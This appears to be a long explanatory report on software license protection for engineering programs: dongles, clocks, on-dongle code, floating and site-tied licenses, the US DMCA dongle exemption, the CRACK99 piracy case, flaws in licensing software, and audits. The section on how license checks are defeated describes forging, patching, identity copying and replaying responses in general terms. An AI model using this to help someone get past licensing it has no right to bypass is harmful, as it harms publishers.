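A license server run by the publisher could store the latest hash for each laptop, but an offline laptop can't reach it. Thales' products store V-Clock's time locally, either on the computer's hard drive or, for licenses with a dongle, inside the dongle. Restoring the hard drive could also restore an earlier time stored there, but a disk backup doesn't include the dongle's contents. An accelerator would likewise need a counter or a fresh nonce that its owner couldn't reset by restoring a disk.

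## Dongles and licenses tied to a site

A disk backup can't copy the contents of a dongle, so a publisher can store secrets, counts and dates there to keep them out of the customer's reach. But the licensed program still runs on the customer's computer, and someone who alters it may be able to make it ignore the dongle. This is harder when more of the program's work requires the dongle.

### From a serial number to a secret key

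The simplest dongle check reads the dongle's serial number. In FlexNet, the command `lmhostid -flexid` prints this number, such as `FLEXID=9-b28520b9`, and the publisher puts it in the license file as the hostid. As with other hostids, someone who replaces the software that reads the number can supply the number without the dongle.

A lecture from the University of Arizona models a dongle in a few lines of Java. The model's presence test always returns the same value, so an imitation only has to return that value too. The model's encoding function combines the input with a secret key using XOR, so a single request with an input of zero returns the key itself.

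Real dongles use much stronger encryption. Thales' *Elements of Sentinel LDK Protection* describes Sentinel dongles that keep their 128-bit keys for AES, a standard cipher, inside the device. A key of that length has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The publisher ships the program with some data it has already encrypted. When the program runs, it sends this data to the dongle for decryption, and a correct result shows that the dongle is there. Thales advises publishers to always do more than check that a dongle is present.

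If the program only compares the dongle's result with an expected value, an attacker can remove the comparison. The protection is stronger if the program needs data that the dongle decrypts, such as a crash solver's table of material properties. Removing the request to the dongle would then leave the solver without its table. But once the dongle has decrypted the table, it is in the computer's ordinary memory, where an attacker can copy it.

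An attacker can also record the dongle's answers. Suppose the publisher stores 1,000 encrypted values in the program, which picks one at random each time it starts. Someone who has the dongle for an afternoon can find all 1,000 values in the program, send them to the dongle and save the results. Thales' *Sentinel LDK Protection Process* says the company randomly encrypts all communication between program and dongle to make imitation harder. That should stop someone who only monitors the USB cable, but not someone who can read the values inside the program.

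If the program sent the dongle a new value, called a nonce, for each check, recordings of old replies would be useless. The program would then have to check a reply that nobody had calculated in advance. With AES, it would need the dongle's secret key, which the customer could extract from the program. A digital signature avoids this problem because the program needs only the public key to check it. The *CodeMeter Developer Guide 7.0* (2019), from the German dongle maker Wibu-Systems, lists two signature methods, ECDSA and RSA, in its table of contents. An attacker could still alter the program to skip the check.

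### Licenses and counters inside the dongle

With FlexNet, the license terms are in a file on the computer and the dongle supplies only a hostid. Other systems store the license in the dongle. Wibu-Systems says its CodeMeter dongles keep all licenses in the secure memory of a smart card chip, so the user needs no license file. One model, described in Wibu-Systems' *CmStick/B*, has about 328 KB of this memory, enough for thousands of licenses, and several publishers can share it.

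Protected memory can also hold a counter. If a customer buys 500 runs of the solver, the dongle can store that number and subtract one for each run. Restoring an old copy of the computer's disk doesn't bring back the used runs. But an altered program might never send the command to subtract, so it's safer to have the dongle subtract a run before it decrypts anything the solver needs.

A dongle's memory wears out after many writes. Thales' *Sentinel HL Driverless Configuration Keys*, a data sheet from August 2022, specifies at least a million write cycles. A program that updated the same counter every minute would reach that number in 694 days. At 50 updates a day, it would take about 55 years.

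The data sheet shows how these features vary between models. "Driverless" means the dongle uses drivers already in the operating system. V-Clock, described earlier, compares the computer's clock with the last recorded time.

| Feature | Basic | Pro | Max | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique serial number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AES keys | 1 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Protected read/write memory | None | 112 bytes | 4 KB | 4 KB |
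| V-Clock | No | Paid upgrade | Yes | Yes |
| Battery-powered clock | No | No | No | Yes |
| Runs program code | Paid upgrade | Paid upgrade | Yes | Yes |

Even the Basic model has an AES key, although it has no unique serial number. It can show that the user has one of the publisher's dongles, but not which customer's dongle it is.

### A clock with a battery

Changing the computer's date doesn't affect a dongle that has its own clock. According to Thales' data sheet, the clock in its Time model drifts by at most 12.8 minutes a year at about room temperature, which hardly matters for a one-year license.

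V-Clock gives weaker protection because it can't measure how long the computer has been off. Suppose an engineer uses a computer for 8 hours a day and sets its clock each morning to the time it shut down the evening before. V-Clock would advance by only 8 hours a day, so a 30-day license would last 90 days. Few companies would accept wrong dates on their files and emails, but the owner of a computer used only for the licensed software might not mind.

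The better clock lasts only as long as its battery, which Thales guarantees for four years. Once the battery is empty, the dongle no longer works for time-limited licenses unless the publisher has configured it to switch to V-Clock, which it does after the user unplugs it and plugs it back in. This fallback protects a customer who has paid for a fifth year, but someone who deliberately drained the battery would also get the weaker clock. The publisher has to decide before the battery dies, because it can't turn the fallback off afterward. The designer of an accelerator with an expiring license would face the same choice if the chip relied on a battery-powered clock.

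Beckhoff, which makes industrial control equipment, sells a license dongle with a button cell that the customer can replace. Wibu-Systems has at least one model with a "virtual real time clock", according to its *USB software protection dongle*.

### Running part of the program on the dongle

The strongest of these designs runs some of the program's code inside the dongle. Thales' *Protecting With AppOnChip (NG Engine)* describes the steps:

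1. Before shipping the program, the publisher chooses which functions to protect. A tool removes their code, leaves placeholders, and stores the code in the program file in encrypted and signed form.
2. When the program reaches a placeholder, it uploads the encrypted code to the dongle.
3. The dongle decrypts the code, runs it and returns the result to the program.

The unencrypted code never appears on the customer's computer. According to Thales' *V-Clock Module*, this limits an attacker to working out what the code does from its inputs and outputs (black-box analysis). Wibu-Systems sells a similar feature called CodeMoving.

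How well the protection works depends on which functions the publisher chooses. If a function always works on the same data, an attacker can record its result and replay it. If it only checks the license, the attacker can remove the call to it. If an earlier release contained the function without protection, the attacker can copy it from there. Thales therefore recommends protecting new functions that the program needs and that process the user's own data. The crash solver's publisher might choose the function that works out which parts of the engineer's car model can touch each other.

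Speed also limits which functions can move to the dongle. The dongle is slower than the computer's processor and holds the code of only one function at a time. A crash simulation may repeat its main calculation millions of times, so that calculation has to stay on the computer. A function that runs once per job is more suitable. Most of the program therefore stays on the computer, where an attacker can study and change it.

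Thales lets any dongle run the code if it has the batch code that the publisher used to protect the program, even if a different dongle holds the license. Running the code therefore shows only that one of the publisher's dongles is available, so the program still needs a separate license check.

### A license that moves with the dongle

FlexNet has two ways to use a dongle to move a license between computers. In the simpler one, the publisher locks the license to the dongle's number. The engineer installs the program, the license file and the dongle's driver on an office computer and a laptop, then carries the dongle between them. Only the computer with the dongle attached can use the license.

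The other arrangement, which uses the keyword `FLOAT_OK`, also lets colleagues share the license through a server. This invented license file covers two dongles:

```
SERVER licsrv1 ANY 27000
VENDOR simco PORT=27010
FEATURE crash_solver simco 12.0 permanent uncounted FLOAT_OK HOSTID=FLEXID=9-4c17a2e0 SIGN="..."
FEATURE crash_solver simco 12.0 permanent uncounted FLOAT_OK HOSTID=FLEXID=9-51d80b3f SIGN="..."
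```

The SERVER line can use the hostid `ANY` because the dongles restrict the licenses instead. While both dongles are plugged into `licsrv1`, two engineers on the network can use the solver. Although the lines are marked "uncounted", each dongle allows only one use at a time. Nobody can use these licenses on the server machine.

Flexera gives these steps for taking a license to a test site:

1. Copy the dongle's FEATURE line to a license file on the laptop, and install the dongle driver. The engineer has to do this only once.
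2. Move the dongle from the server to the laptop. The license is no longer available on the network.
3. Disconnect the laptop from the network and use the solver.
4. After the trip, plug the dongle back into the server and run the command `lmreread`. Until someone runs it, the license doesn't return to the pool.

A dongle can be in only one place, so the server and the laptop don't each have to time the loan, as they do with a borrowed license. An engineer whose tests overrun can keep using the solver without reconnecting, and can bring the license back early whether or not the publisher permits early returns.

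The drawback of lending a dongle is that the loan has no end date. A borrowed license returns to the pool when the loan expires, even if the laptop is lost. If a dongle with a permanent license is lost, the license never returns to the pool, and whoever has the dongle and the license line can use the solver indefinitely. A publisher can limit this loss by giving the license an expiry date.

Each mobile license also needs its own dongle and FEATURE line, so ten mobile solver licenses would take up ten USB ports on the server. A company whose engineers rarely travel might ask for two mobile licenses and keep the other eight as ordinary floating licenses. The arrangement dates from version 8.0 of FLEXlm, FlexNet's predecessor, and Revenera still includes it in the current administration guide, dated March 2026 (*License Models*, 2026).

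### One dongle for a whole office

A network dongle stays plugged into one computer and serves others, so the office doesn't need one on every desk. SKM, which publishes software for designing electrical power systems, explains the setup in *Configuring Network Driverless Red USB Key on client/workstation machines*. On each workstation, the user enters the IP address of the computer that holds the dongle, and the dongle should appear in the workstation's list within a few minutes.

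According to Thales' *End-User Keys*, all of its driverless dongles except the Basic model support network licenses. Thales' *Sentinel HL NetTime* says the company no longer offers new customers NetTime, a separate model for time-limited network licenses, because the latest Time dongles can also serve a network.

A network dongle that holds the whole license pool is a single point of failure. If someone unplugs it by mistake, all ten engineers may lose their licenses, whereas losing one of ten `FLOAT_OK` dongles affects only one license. Sharing also slows down any code that runs on the dongle. If ten copies of the solver call different protected functions, the dongle has to keep replacing one function's code with another's.

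Even a dongle meant for a single computer doesn't have to be near its user. Thales' *Virtual Connection of HL Keys* explains that a customer can plug the dongle into a device that shares USB ports over a network. A physical or virtual machine elsewhere can then use the dongle as if it were plugged in locally. This helps people whose computers have no free USB port or are in a distant data center. Thales recommends four such devices from the manufacturer SEH Technology, which have been tested with its dongles.

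A correct response from a dongle therefore proves that the program can reach the device and that somebody has it. It doesn't show which building the dongle is in or where the engineer is sitting. An accelerator that signs a nonce would have the same limitation, since the signature would identify the chip but not the country it was in.

### Three ways to tie a license to a site

A license described as "tied to a site" can be one whose dongle is in a server at that site, one whose software accepts only certain network addresses, or one whose contract names a place. These restrictions can have different effects.

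FlexNet uses a special hostid to limit a license to a network. If the publisher adds `HOSTID=INTERNET=10.10.10.*` to a FEATURE line, only computers whose addresses begin with 10.10.10 can use the license, which allows at most 256 computers. The pattern `198.156.*.*` would allow up to 65,536. Flexera says the main use is to limit access by subnet, "implying geographic area".

An IP address is only weakly tied to a location. Addresses beginning with 10 are for private networks, and any organization can use them anywhere. A company could use the range `10.10.10.*` in both Detroit and Singapore. A VPN, which connects a remote computer to the office network, can also give an engineer at home an IP address in the office's range.

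VPNs can also cause the opposite problem. Flexera warns that when a Windows computer connects to a VPN, FlexNet's address command returns the VPN's address instead of the physical network card's. An engineer in the right office could therefore have the wrong address. Flexera's remedy is to reorder the network adapters in the Windows registry, which means the computer's own settings can determine the address the license check receives.

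A contract can define the site as a building, everything within a certain distance of an address, or a country. The choice matters even to honest customers, because a license limited to one building might not cover a new office across the street. A license limited to a country would allow engineers to work from home but might not cover a two-week trip to a test track abroad. The contract also has to specify whether it restricts the location of the server, the engineer or both.

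Suppose the solver's contract requires every user to be within five miles of a test center in Detroit. The company has a network dongle in its server there, and the license works only from the office's IP address range. The table shows how some ordinary changes would affect each of the three restrictions.

| What happens | Dongle in the server | Network limit | Five-mile contract term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
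| An engineer connects through the VPN from a house 20 miles away | Allows it | Allows it if the laptop gets an office address | Forbids it |
| The company moves the server, dongle and staff to another state and keeps the same private addresses | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| The Detroit office changes its address range | Allows it | Blocks everyone | Allows it |
| The company opens a second building two miles away with different addresses | Allows it if the buildings share a network | Blocks the new building | Allows it |

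In the first two rows, the solver runs normally although the company is breaking its contract. In the last two, an address change locks out people who are entitled to use it. A publisher that cares about the engineer's actual location has to rely mainly on the contract and on records that the customer largely controls.

### Lost, broken and outdated dongles

Licenses on a CodeMeter dongle avoid a common problem because they stay valid when the customer changes the computer's hardware, according to CODESYS, a publisher of industrial control software. But the customer has to buy the dongle and keep both it and the software it depends on working.

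An undamaged dongle can stop working after an operating-system upgrade because its driver fails. Thales' *Upgrading Sentinel HL Keys* says its driverless dongles are less vulnerable to this. A publisher can convert some older dongles to the driverless type at the customer's site, keeping the licenses and memory already on them. FlexNet dongles still need a driver on every computer where an engineer uses them. Older ones may also need a parallel port (the wide connector once used for printers) set to bidirectional mode.

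A permanent license can also outlast its dongle. Thales promises that its dongles will retain their data for at least ten years. Even a well-kept dongle may eventually need replacing, and by then its maker may have stopped producing that model or gone out of business. Another company's dongle can't simply take its place, because the program checks for the original maker's hardware and secret keys.

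A damaged dongle is easier for a publisher to deal with than a lost or stolen one. The customer can send a damaged dongle back, so the publisher can be confident that nobody else will use it. A customer who reports a loss or theft can't do this, and the publisher has to decide whether to believe the report. If it sends a replacement with a permanent license and the customer still has the original, the customer has two licenses for the price of one. If it refuses, an honest customer has to buy the license again.

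The publisher can't be sure of disabling a missing dongle, because it may never again be plugged into a computer with an internet connection. The publisher could issue a replacement that expires after a month, to give the customer time to search, or sell licenses that expire every year, so that someone else can use a lost dongle for at most a year. A customer can reduce the risk of losing dongles by keeping them in a locked server room and sharing them over the network, but then an engineer at a test site with no network connection can't use them.

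### The US exemption for obsolete dongles

If a dongle fails and nobody sells a replacement, the customer may want to bypass the software's check for it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, even for people who have paid for them. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

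The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (October 2000) contained the first set of exemptions, including a class similar to the later ones for dongles. In 2003 the Copyright Office exempted programs that users could no longer open because of a faulty dongle, provided the dongle was also obsolete. The exemption continued in 2006 as one of six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

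According to the rule published in 2010, Joseph Montoro, representing Spectrum Software, asked the Copyright Office for the exemption to cover dongles that were obsolete, had failed, or were incompatible with the operating system or the computer's hardware. Software industry representatives didn't oppose renewing the existing exemption but objected to any expansion of it.

The U.S. Copyright Office renewed the exemption for dongles that were both faulty and obsolete. A dongle counted as obsolete if its maker no longer produced it, or if a replacement or repair was no longer reasonably available. When such a dongle stops working, the customer has no other way to use software they lawfully acquired. The Register also found no evidence that the exemption had harmed the market for dongle-protected software since 2000.

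Montoro's wider request failed for lack of detail. On operating systems, the Register wanted to know exactly what caused the incompatibility, how many people it affected and whether they could solve it lawfully. On hardware, the Register accepted that parallel ports seemed to be disappearing, but found too little evidence that they were obsolete or would be within three years. The exemption therefore didn't cover an engineer whose parallel-port dongle still worked but whose new computer lacked the port.

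The same rule rejected an exemption for works that depend on a remote authentication server. Christopher Soghoian, of Harvard's Berkman Center, had argued that customers should be able to bypass authentication if a store shut down its server. He gave examples of stores that had closed, but the Register found no evidence that any customer had yet lost access and considered the prediction of future losses too weak. The proposal concerned music, films and software from online stores, but customers could also lose access to an engineering program that has to contact its publisher's server if the publisher shut that server down.

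The dongle exemption covered only the act of bypassing the check. A separate part of the law still banned the sale of tools for doing so. A customer who lacked the skill to alter the program might therefore have had the right to bypass a dead dongle but no lawful way to buy a tool to do it.

The Library of Congress' *Statement of the Librarian of Congress Relating to Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2006) says that exemptions expire after three years "unless proponents prove their case once again". The exemption for dongles seems to have lapsed in October 2012, because the list that took effect then has no class for them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2012) explains that an earlier exemption creates no presumption in favor of a new one, and that supporters must present fresh evidence about the next three years. The software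 industry had accepted the dongle exemption in 2010, but that couldn't renew it unless someone made the case again.

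## How license checks have been defeated

A customer whose dongle has failed may defeat a license check only to run software it has paid for. Other people do it to run software they never bought, or more copies than they bought. Each of their attacks breaks one of four assumptions behind the check, and which assumption it breaks largely determines whether a single success unlocks one machine or every copy of the program.

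| Assumption | How it fails | What one success unlocks | What publishers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the publisher can sign licenses | Someone learns the signing secret, or finds a flaw in the signature check | Every copy that relies on that secret or check, on any machine | Public-key signatures, which keep the signing key off customers' computers |
| Nobody has altered the programs that check the license | Someone removes or changes the check | Every copy of that release, on any machine | Disguised code, tamper alarms, functions that run on a dongle |
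| Each machine or dongle has a unique identity | Someone gives a second machine the identity of the first | Extra copies of one genuine license | Composite hostids, security chips, dongles with secret keys |
| Nobody can return stored records to an earlier state | The owner restores an old copy or sets back the clock | One machine's expired or used-up license | Anchors, protected counters, dongles with clocks |

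### Forged licenses

GLOBEtrotter once estimated how long an attacker would need to guess a FLEXlm license key. The attacker would have to find two 32-bit numbers, each with about 4 billion possible values. At 4 billion combinations a minute, a rate GLOBEtrotter called extremely optimistic, the search would take 2 billion minutes on average, or about 3,800 years.

Attackers could avoid guessing by extracting the secret seeds that Reprise Software describes. Anyone who had a publisher's seeds could sign a license for any number of users on any machine. To recover, the publisher would have had to change its seeds and send new programs and licenses to its customers.

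Public-key signatures solve this problem only for publishers that use them. A Revenera table lists nine ways to configure FlexNet's signatures, and four still use the old shared-secret method.

The check itself can also have a flaw. In 2020, researchers at the security company Claroty found a way around the signatures on some CodeMeter licenses. CISA's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that an attacker without a publisher's private key could forge a license that appeared to come from that publisher. The flaw affected only one type of license, which CodeMeter uses in place of a dongle, and only in versions before 6.90.

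### Altered programs

An attacker who can't forge a license may be able to change the program so that it runs without one. In a comment on Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher News*, a software company reported cracks that alter both its application and its vendor daemon. The attackers probably changed both programs because both check the license.

Anyone with a copy of the altered files can use them, usually on any machine, but they normally work with only one release of the software. The next release contains new code, and the publisher may have moved or changed the check, so the attacker has to repeat at least part of the work.

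Publishers try to slow that work and to detect the result. BetaNews' *Tamper resistant licensing protects applications from theft* describes a Flexera product that does both. Since version 11.19.9, released in 2025, FlexNet's vendor daemon has been able to report suspected piracy to the application, the publisher's systems and the server's log. Someone who has altered the daemon could presumably remove those reports too. When Revenera announced the feature, it still listed tamper protection as a future improvement.

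### Copied identities and replayed messages

Copying a machine's identity is useful only with a genuine license. A company that gives a second server the network address of `licsrv1` gains ten more solver licenses. An outsider would have to obtain the license file and imitate the same server.

A composite hostid combines several identifiers, which makes it harder to imitate. FlexNet's 2026 R1 release can tell a publisher what percentage of a composite hostid has changed, which could help the publisher distinguish a repaired server with one new part from a copy on different hardware. The 2026 R2 release adds controls based on time zones to detect people using licenses outside their permitted region. However, customers can normally change a computer's time zone, just as they can change its clock.

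Restoring an old disk image or setting back a clock usually extends only the license on that machine. A replay attack is similar, but it reuses an old message instead of an old record. For example, an application that accepted recorded heartbeats might keep running after losing contact with the license server. Revenera fixed weaknesses of this kind in 2026 R2. As with dongles, the usual defense is a nonce in each request.

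### CRACK99

Xiang Li, who lived in Chengdu, China, sold cracked engineering software through a website called CRACK99. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2013), from the case United States v. Xiang Li, describes more than 700 sales between April 2008 and June 2011. The site advertised over 2,000 products for work such as aerospace simulation, electronic design and mining. From January 2010, some of the buyers were undercover US agents, whose purchases included these:

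| Software | Use | Price on CRACK99 | List value | Price as a share of list value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite Tool Kit 8.0 | Simulating satellites, aircraft and missiles | $1,000 | Over $150,000 | Under 0.7% |
| Satellite Tool Kit 9.2.1 | The same | $2,000 | Over $240,000 | Under 0.9% |
| Three Altera Quartus II products | Designing circuits for reprogrammable chips | $340 | Over $10,000 | Under 3.4% |
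| HyperSizer, two versions | Analyzing stress and weight in aircraft structures | $200 | About $50,000 | About 0.4% |

Li was selling the newer version of Satellite Tool Kit within weeks of its release.

Loosely organized groups, mostly in China and Russia, disabled the software's license controls and posted the cracked copies on web forums. Li obtained these copies, sold them by email and helped customers install them. He told one customer that the cracked version needed no dongle but came without updates. When another customer worried about a message that the license would expire in January 2010, Li replied that he had edited the time limit.

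More than a third of the purchases came from people in the United States, including small business owners, students, inventors and government contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy* (2013). Other buyers included employees of foreign governments. A NASA electronics engineer bought 12 programs worth over $1.2 million and used them for consulting jobs. The chief scientist of a defense contractor in Kentucky bought 10, worth over $600,000, and used them to design parts for military helicopters and Patriot missiles. A buyer in Syria paid $185 for a chip design program worth about $24,000, after its American publisher had explained that US law prohibited the sale.

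These customers could use a cracked program without knowing how to crack one. Prosecutors listed 144 sales of eight products, and Li sold each product between 11 and 25 times. Buyers of the same product may have received different versions, but one crack could probably work for many of them.

Li and his customers exchanged over 25,000 emails, or about 35 per sale, many of them about installation. Prosecutors argued that cracked engineering software often wouldn't run without the help of middlemen like Li. They had a reason to emphasize his role, because they wanted a longer sentence for managing part of a criminal operation. But the number of emails suggests that complicated licensing systems made cracked copies harder to use.

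Several publishers had ordered Li to stop selling their software, and he told the agents that he deleted such notices. In June 2011 the agents persuaded him to meet them on Saipan, a US island in the Pacific, and arrested him there. He pleaded guilty to two conspiracy charges, one for wire fraud and one for criminal copyright infringement. Prosecutors asked for 17 and a half years in prison, and he received 12. The Kentucky scientist received one year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

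### How common cracking is

Prosecutors valued the software Li sold at more than $100 million. Following federal sentencing guidelines, they multiplied the number of copies by the retail price, which doesn't measure what publishers lost, and they stopped counting once the total passed $100 million. About $80 million of it came from 21 copies of Catia, a design program from Dassault Systèmes, at $3.8 million each. Prosecutors traced only a little over $60,000 in payments to Li, not counting money sent through foreign payment companies.

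Li wanted the court to use his income instead. Prosecutors replied that stealing the Hope Diamond wouldn't be a $25 crime just because the thief sold it for $25. But unlike a museum that has lost a diamond, a publisher can still sell its software, so its loss depends on how many of Li's customers would otherwise have paid the full price. A defense contractor might have, but a student who could afford $200 probably wouldn't have spent $50,000, and the buyer in Syria couldn't have bought a license legally.

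Trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance, which represents software publishers, have estimated unlicensed use by subtracting the number of licenses sold from the number of programs installed. They estimate installations by surveying computer users, and licenses from sales figures. A small error in the survey can have a large effect on the result. Suppose publishers have sold 7,000 licenses for 1,000 computers. A survey average of ten programs per computer would give 3,000 unlicensed programs out of 10,000, or 30%. If the true average were nine, the rate would be 2,000 out of 9,000, or 22%.

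Floating licenses also make this method overcount unlicensed copies. A company may legitimately install a program on fifty computers and buy ten licenses, but subtraction would count forty of those copies as unlicensed. It is also hard to infer much about simulation or chip design programs from an average for all PC software.

Companies that sell protection against piracy also have a stake in how common it is thought to be. A Flexera vice president told BetaNews that the revenue lost to unauthorized use was "staggering". Revenera calls piracy widespread and advises publishers to use infringement data to find sales leads. These statements may be true, but they aren't evidence of a particular piracy rate.

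CRACK99's records show about 18 sales a month by one seller, which is only a minimum for the trade in cracked software. People who could install cracks without help could get them from the forums instead of from Li. The Kentucky scientist obtained over $2.3 million worth of software from Chinese and Russian sellers, so most of it, by value, seems to have come from someone other than Li.

Li sold about 550 titles from some 200 publishers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Pleads Guilty To $100 Million Internet Software Piracy Conspiracy*. The records show that cracks were available for a wide range of engineering software, but the share of engineers who used them is unknown.

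### Security flaws in the licensing software

Licensing software can also put honest customers at risk. It often runs with high privileges and accepts network connections, so a flaw may let an outsider take over the computer. Most such flaws, unlike CodeMeter's signature flaw, are of little use to a customer who wants to avoid paying, because the customer's administrator already controls the machine.

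In 2016 and 2017, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found 14 flaws in Sentinel, then owned by Gemalto and now by Thales. *A silver bullet for the attacker*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that the vulnerable service ran with the highest privileges in Windows. Its developers had disguised the code to make it hard to study, but had left out standard protections against a common type of attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in popular license manager* (2017) warned that plugging in a dongle could install the vulnerable software automatically.

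A 2011 market study gave Sentinel 40% of the license control market in North America and over 60% in Europe. ICS-CERT's *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager*, a US government advisory, rated the worst flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity and recommended version 7.6, available since July 2017. Kaspersky had reported the first 11 flaws early that year, but Gemalto didn't tell Kaspersky about a fix until late June, after repeated requests. When Kaspersky published its findings, its researchers heard from several companies whose products included Sentinel. These companies hadn't known about the problem and were still using vulnerable versions.

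Claroty found six flaws in CodeMeter that together received a severity score of 10. A mistake in how CodeMeter generated encryption keys cut the time needed to find one from potentially days to a few seconds. In another attack, the attacker could install a forged license on an engineer's computer once the engineer visited a malicious web page. Such a license could crash the software, including programs that control factory equipment. Wibu-Systems fixed all six flaws in version 7.10a, released in August 2020. CISA's advisory links to notices from 15 companies whose products were affected, including Siemens, Rockwell Automation and ABB.

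FlexNet has had serious flaws too. In 2016, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned that an attacker might be able to run code on a FlexNet license server over the network without logging in. An attacker with an ordinary account on the server machine could exploit another flaw, in the newer license server manager, `lmadmin`. According to Securelist's *Beware of the license manager*, the attacker could run code inside the license service and, under some conditions, take full control of the machine.

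Researchers have continued to find flaws in Sentinel and CodeMeter. Thales' *Vulnerability in Sentinel HASP Runtime* (2025) describes a flaw in the Windows installer. Tenable's *CVE-2026-3457* (2026) describes another, which lets an attacker plant malicious code in a Sentinel web page. In *Thales Sentinel LDK Runtime Stored XSS* (2026), CISA advises users to upgrade. CISA's *Siemens Wibu CodeMeter Runtime* covers a flaw that could give a user extra privileges just after installation.

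In August 2026 the Dutch government's cybersecurity center (NCSC) reported five more CodeMeter flaws in *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in CodeMeter Runtime van Wibu-Systems* (2026). Vector's *WIBU CodeMeter Runtime (Windows)* (2026) describes one that only someone with an account on the computer can exploit. According to Vector's *WIBU CodeMeter Runtime* (2026), the network flaws affect only computers that serve licenses to others, which CodeMeter does not do by default. But a company that shares floating licenses through CodeMeter needs such a server.

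The table gives the highest score in each case, using version 3 of the standard severity scale. Scores can differ a lot between versions. The 2026 Sentinel flaw, for instance, scores 5.4 in version 3 and 8.3 in version 4.

| Year | Product | Severity (out of 10) | What the attacker needs | Fixed in version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Sentinel | 9.9 | Network access | 7.6 |
| 2020 | CodeMeter | 10.0 | Network access | 7.10a |
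| 2024 | FlexNet (`lmadmin`) | 7.8 | An account on the server machine | 11.19.6.0 |
| 2024 | Sentinel installer | 7.8 | Access to the computer | 9.16 |
| 2025 | CodeMeter | 8.2 | Access to the computer just after installation | 8.30a |
| 2026 | Sentinel | 5.4 | A low-level account, and a user who opens the affected page | 10.22 |
| 2026 | CodeMeter | 8.6 | Network access to a CodeMeter license server | 8.41a or 9.10 |

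A fix may take a long time to reach customers because it has to pass from the licensing company to each publisher and then to each customer. FlexNet's 2024 R1 release fixed the `lmadmin` flaw, but CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxure (Update A)* shows that in March 2025 fewer than half of the 11 affected Schneider Electric product lines had a fix. A flaw in the license check of an AI accelerator could take even longer to repair if the chip had no network connection.

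Some customers never get the fix because they keep using old software. Safe Software's *FME Floating License Server Vulnerabilities Due to Legacy FlexLM Versions* warns that retired versions of the FlexNet server have publicly known flaws that nobody patches anymore. A company with a permanent license may see little reason to replace a server that still works. For the Schneider Electric flaw, Kaspersky advises removing the floating license manager wherever nobody needs it and using node-locked licenses if possible.

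## Audits, usage reports and lawsuits

A company can break its software contract without forging a license or altering a program. Ansys' *License Terms* (2025), for example, limit borrowing to 90 days a year in total and forbid customers to use the software to create a competing product. Synopsys, which publishes chip design software, requires written approval before a customer permanently moves a license server out of its agreed area. A license server counts how many people are using a program but has no information about what they are designing. Publishers enforce terms like these through usage records, audits and sometimes lawsuits.

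### What the contract allows

An audit clause gives the publisher the right to inspect a customer's use of the software. Ansys' clause covers these points:

| Subject | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Notice | "Upon fifteen days prior notice to Customer" |
| Frequency | "no more than once per year" |
| Cost of the audit | "at Ansys's own cost" |
| Access | "Customer's premises during business hours" and "all relevant data, files and information" |
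| Back payment | "the then current list price", plus any other damages, "within thirty days" |

Ansys can audit a customer using its own staff or an independent audit firm. If a license covers several sites, Ansys can also ask once a year for a usage report from the license manager. The report lists the sites, machine identifiers, dates, times and hours of use. The customer has 20 days to supply it and can leave out personal information.

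Other publishers divide the costs differently. FTI Consulting reviewed publishers' audit clauses and found that they commonly specify when a customer with too few licenses must pay for the audit. A sample clause in *Contracts to Compliance* (2025), from the in-house lawyers' association ACC, requires the customer to buy the missing licenses "at 125% of the list price".

Some contracts also require customers to keep records of their use. Cadence, another publisher of chip design software, requires customers to "keep full and accurate records" of their authorized use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026). Cadence can audit those records and charge for any shortfall. Cadence's (2026) academic terms also require records of research projects, including students' projects. A customer that deleted its logs could therefore be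 in breach even if it had never used an unlicensed copy.

### An audit of the crash solver

Suppose the company with ten crash solver licenses replaced its broken license server. Someone later repaired the old one, and a team went on using it with its old license file. An audit might go like this:

1. On 1 September the publisher gives 15 days' notice. It asks for a list of license servers, their license files and logs, and the computers that have the solver.
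2. The auditor visits on 16 September and checks the company's answers against its machines.
3. The auditor adds up the purchases, which come to ten licenses. The fifty installed copies don't matter, because the company bought floating licenses.
4. The auditor combines the logs of the two servers. The new server never lent more than nine licenses at once, and the old one never more than six. Those peaks came months apart, so adding them to get 15 would overstate the use. The most licenses in use at any one moment was 13.
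5. The company reviews the finding that it is three licenses short. It disputes one of them, because a network fault had made the server count one engineer twice.
6. The two sides agree on a payment, and the company shuts down the old server.

Neither server lent more than ten licenses, so each log would look normal by itself. The auditor found the extra use only because the company disclosed both servers.

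How much the company pays depends heavily on the contract. If the solver's list price is $40,000 and the company normally gets a 30% discount, three licenses could cost $120,000 at list price or $150,000 at 125% of list price. ACC advises customers who can't remove an audit clause to negotiate the right to review the results, pay only for undisputed findings and buy at their usual rate. With those terms, the company would pay $56,000 for the two undisputed licenses and could keep disputing the third.

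### What the records can show

FlexNet's debug log is the text file with the OUT and IN entries. Its report log is more detailed, but the administrator has to enable it. Revenera supplies a tool, `lmreporter`, that uses debug logs to show usage over time, peak use and denials (requests the server refused).

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss | How a customer could interfere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
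| Debug log | Who used a license, on which computer and when | Use through an undisclosed server | Edit or delete it, or exclude some types of entry |
| Report log | A more detailed usage history | Everything before the administrator enabled it | Never enable it, or withhold old files |
| Peak use | The most licenses in use at one time | Whether a person was using each one | Withhold the log for the busiest weeks |
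| Denials | How often the pool was too small | How people worked after a refusal | Exclude denials from the log |
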